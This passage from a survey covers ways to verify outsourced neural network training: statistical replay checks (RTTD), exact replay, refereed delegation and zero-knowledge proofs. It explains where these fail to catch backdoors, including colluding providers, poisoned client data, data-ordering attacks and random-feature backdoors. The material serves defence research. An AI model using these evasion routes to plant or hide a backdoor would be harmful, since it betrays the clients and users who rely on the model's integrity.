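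RTTD is weakest at the start of training, when the weights are random and honest runs diverge quickly. At that stage it classified only 74% of providers correctly. The researchers argue that the network would forget a backdoor planted so early, and they confirmed this on CIFAR-10. But they did not try a backdoor trained to survive further training, like the one by Pham and colleagues. Honest models also scattered too widely to form a group when the learning rate was ten times higher.

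### The price of a check

If the client checks m sub-runs in a run of T steps, a single manipulated step falls into a checked part with probability

m · k / T

and the checks add m · k · (n − 1) training steps. The CIFAR-10 run had about 90,000 steps. Checking 9 of the 45 sub-runs gives a 20% chance of covering one manipulated step, and with 16 providers it adds 270,000 steps, three times the original training. The odds improve if the attacker has to keep reinforcing the backdoor. If the attacker tampers with ten sub-runs, the chance that the client checks at least one of them is about 92%. Fewer providers would make this cheaper, but the statistical test needs about six honest ones to exceed 95% accuracy, whether the total is 8 or 22.

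With only five providers, the researchers had to switch to another outlier test and chose its threshold by looking at their results. With three, they sent the same job to each provider five times, and RTTD still identified the one malicious provider, which returned the same backdoored model each time.

### When the assumptions fail

Sending repeated jobs to the same provider breaks the assumption that malicious providers do not collude. Colluding providers can return nearly identical models, which form a tighter group than those from honest providers. RTTD withstood this when ten of the 15 models came from honest providers, but if at least half come from colluders, the client may mistake the colluders' models for the honest providers' and flag the rest.

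RTTD also fails to detect a backdoor if the client's own data contain poisoned examples or the client's software contains the malicious loss code that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described. Honest providers will then all train the same backdoor, and their models will agree.

The client also has to specify the training in advance. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training in scientific work, points out that researchers usually do not know the final network design or settings until they have tried some, so it fixes the procedure only after they have done so. A client who relies on a company's expertise to make these choices has no exact procedure to send to the other providers.

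Someone who downloads a finished model is even worse off. They usually have neither the training data nor the intermediate weights, and no honest provider has repeated any of the training steps. RTTD cannot help them, and most people who use a published encoder are in this position.

### Secretly chosen randomness

A trainer might also run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but choose the random numbers secretly, as in the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. If the provider draws the random features, RTTD should miss this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues' proof covers every efficient test of the model, including comparing Zest signatures. But RTTD lets the client choose the initial weights. The features in this construction never change during training, so a client who draws them can check that they come back unaltered. The same precaution would work for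 the deep networks whose first layer stays random.

An attacker can still exploit the randomness used during training, planting a backdoor with clean data alone by choosing the order in which the network sees it. Jia and colleagues expect the resulting updates to stand out from those produced by randomly ordered data, but they did not test this.

Fixing the random seed as well would remove this choice, because the seed determines the order of the data and the random changes to the images. The trainer must not pick the seed, or they could try many and keep the most useful one. For a similar reason, *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a model has been made to forget data, uses publicly verifiable randomness to select its training batches.

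Even with a fixed seed, two honest runs can produce different weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) traces this to rounding on different types of graphics processor. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice, one addition at a time, gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Different types of processor add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results differ. A fixed seed would still shrink the differences that RTTD has to tolerate, so an attacker could change less without being detected.

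### Training that others can repeat exactly

If the rounding is identical too, the client no longer needs to measure a distance or run a statistical test, because any difference in the weights shows that somebody departed from the procedure. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model this way. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every machine and computes each random number from the seed and its position, so the result does not depend on how many processors share the work. Anyone can replay a training step on ordinary hardware and compare the outcome bit for bit.

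On the 48 processors used for the run, this training was about five times slower than optimised ordinary training, not counting the time to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, after every step. The released run included hashing, and the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report imply that training with hashing was about 6.7 times slower than optimised ordinary training.

Unlike RTTD, exact replay can help someone who downloads a model, but only if the publisher releases the data, code and intermediate weights. One person cannot feasibly replay the whole run on ordinary hardware, so the plan relies on many volunteers who each check some of the steps, and it would miss tampering in any step that nobody replays.

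With refereed delegation, the client doesn't have to replay every training step. Two or more providers train the whole model and record hashes along the way. If their final weights differ, a binary search through the hashes finds the first step on which they disagree, and only that step needs checking. For 90,000 steps, the search takes about 17 comparisons. The method needs just one honest provider, compared with about six for RTTD. *Verde* (2025) applies the method to machine learning and reports that exactly repeatable arithmetic made training a one-billion-parameter Llama model 1.6 times as expensive. The client also has to pay each provider for a complete run.

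### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a second provider. The trainer commits to the data and weights by publishing short fingerprints that make later changes detectable. The trainer then writes the training step as equations between whole numbers and proves that they hold. Most of a neural network's computation is long sums, which a method called sumcheck can verify efficiently. For a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the verifier sends n random challenges, one per round, and each round halves the remaining sum. A trainer who cheats will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the data and weights secret.

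Researchers have proved training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on a single example, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured the same system again. The table gives the measurements for one step at different input lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The slowdown is relative to running the step without proving it.

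| Model size | Input length | Proving time | Verification time | Peak GPU memory | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38 s | 11.6 s | 13.6 GB | 5,000 times |
| 7 billion | 512 | 76 s | 17.7 s | 18.5 GB | 9,000 times |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 39.7 s | 39.9 GB | 11,100 times |
| 13 billion | 64 | 45 s | 12.8 s | 20.6 GB | not given |
| 13 billion | 512 | 95 s | 20.2 s | 27.2 GB | not given |
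| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 46.9 s | 56.2 GB | not given |

At 327 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost four days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step and combines the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. But Xia and colleagues list that paper's model size as not reported, so the two speeds are hard to compare.

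Proving that a trainer built an entire network honestly is further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, proving a run of 90,000 steps, like the one in the RTTD experiments, would take more than two and a half years.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove only that a finished model achieves a certain score on test data, which takes less computation. The auditor picks the data after the trainer has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. Such a proof does little against backdoors, because the auditor does not know the trigger and a backdoored model scores well on data without it.

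Existing proofs also check a rounded version of the training, because they use whole numbers instead of the floating-point arithmetic of normal training. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient interactive proofs for general arithmetic circuits in which both sides may calculate approximately. The result is theoretical, with no measurements on neural networks. Secure hardware is much faster, but the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

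Even a complete proof shows only that the trainer ran the declared algorithm on the committed data. The basic BadNets attack is ordinary training on poisoned examples, so a dishonest publisher could give a valid proof for a backdoored model. The proof's zero-knowledge property would hide the poisoned examples. To rule this out, the client has to supply the training data, or somebody the client trusts has to inspect it.
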